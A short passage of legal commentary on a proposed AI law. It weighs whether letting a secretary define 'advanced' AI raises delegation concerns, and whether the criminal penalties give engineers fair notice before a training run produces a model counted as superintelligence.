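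The secretary's freedom to define "advanced" AI is less of a constitutional problem than it may seem, since courts have long let Congress leave details to agencies if the law gives them a guiding principle. The criminal penalties need more precision, because a court could throw out a charge if an engineer had no fair way of knowing, before starting a training run, that the resulting model would count as superintelligence.
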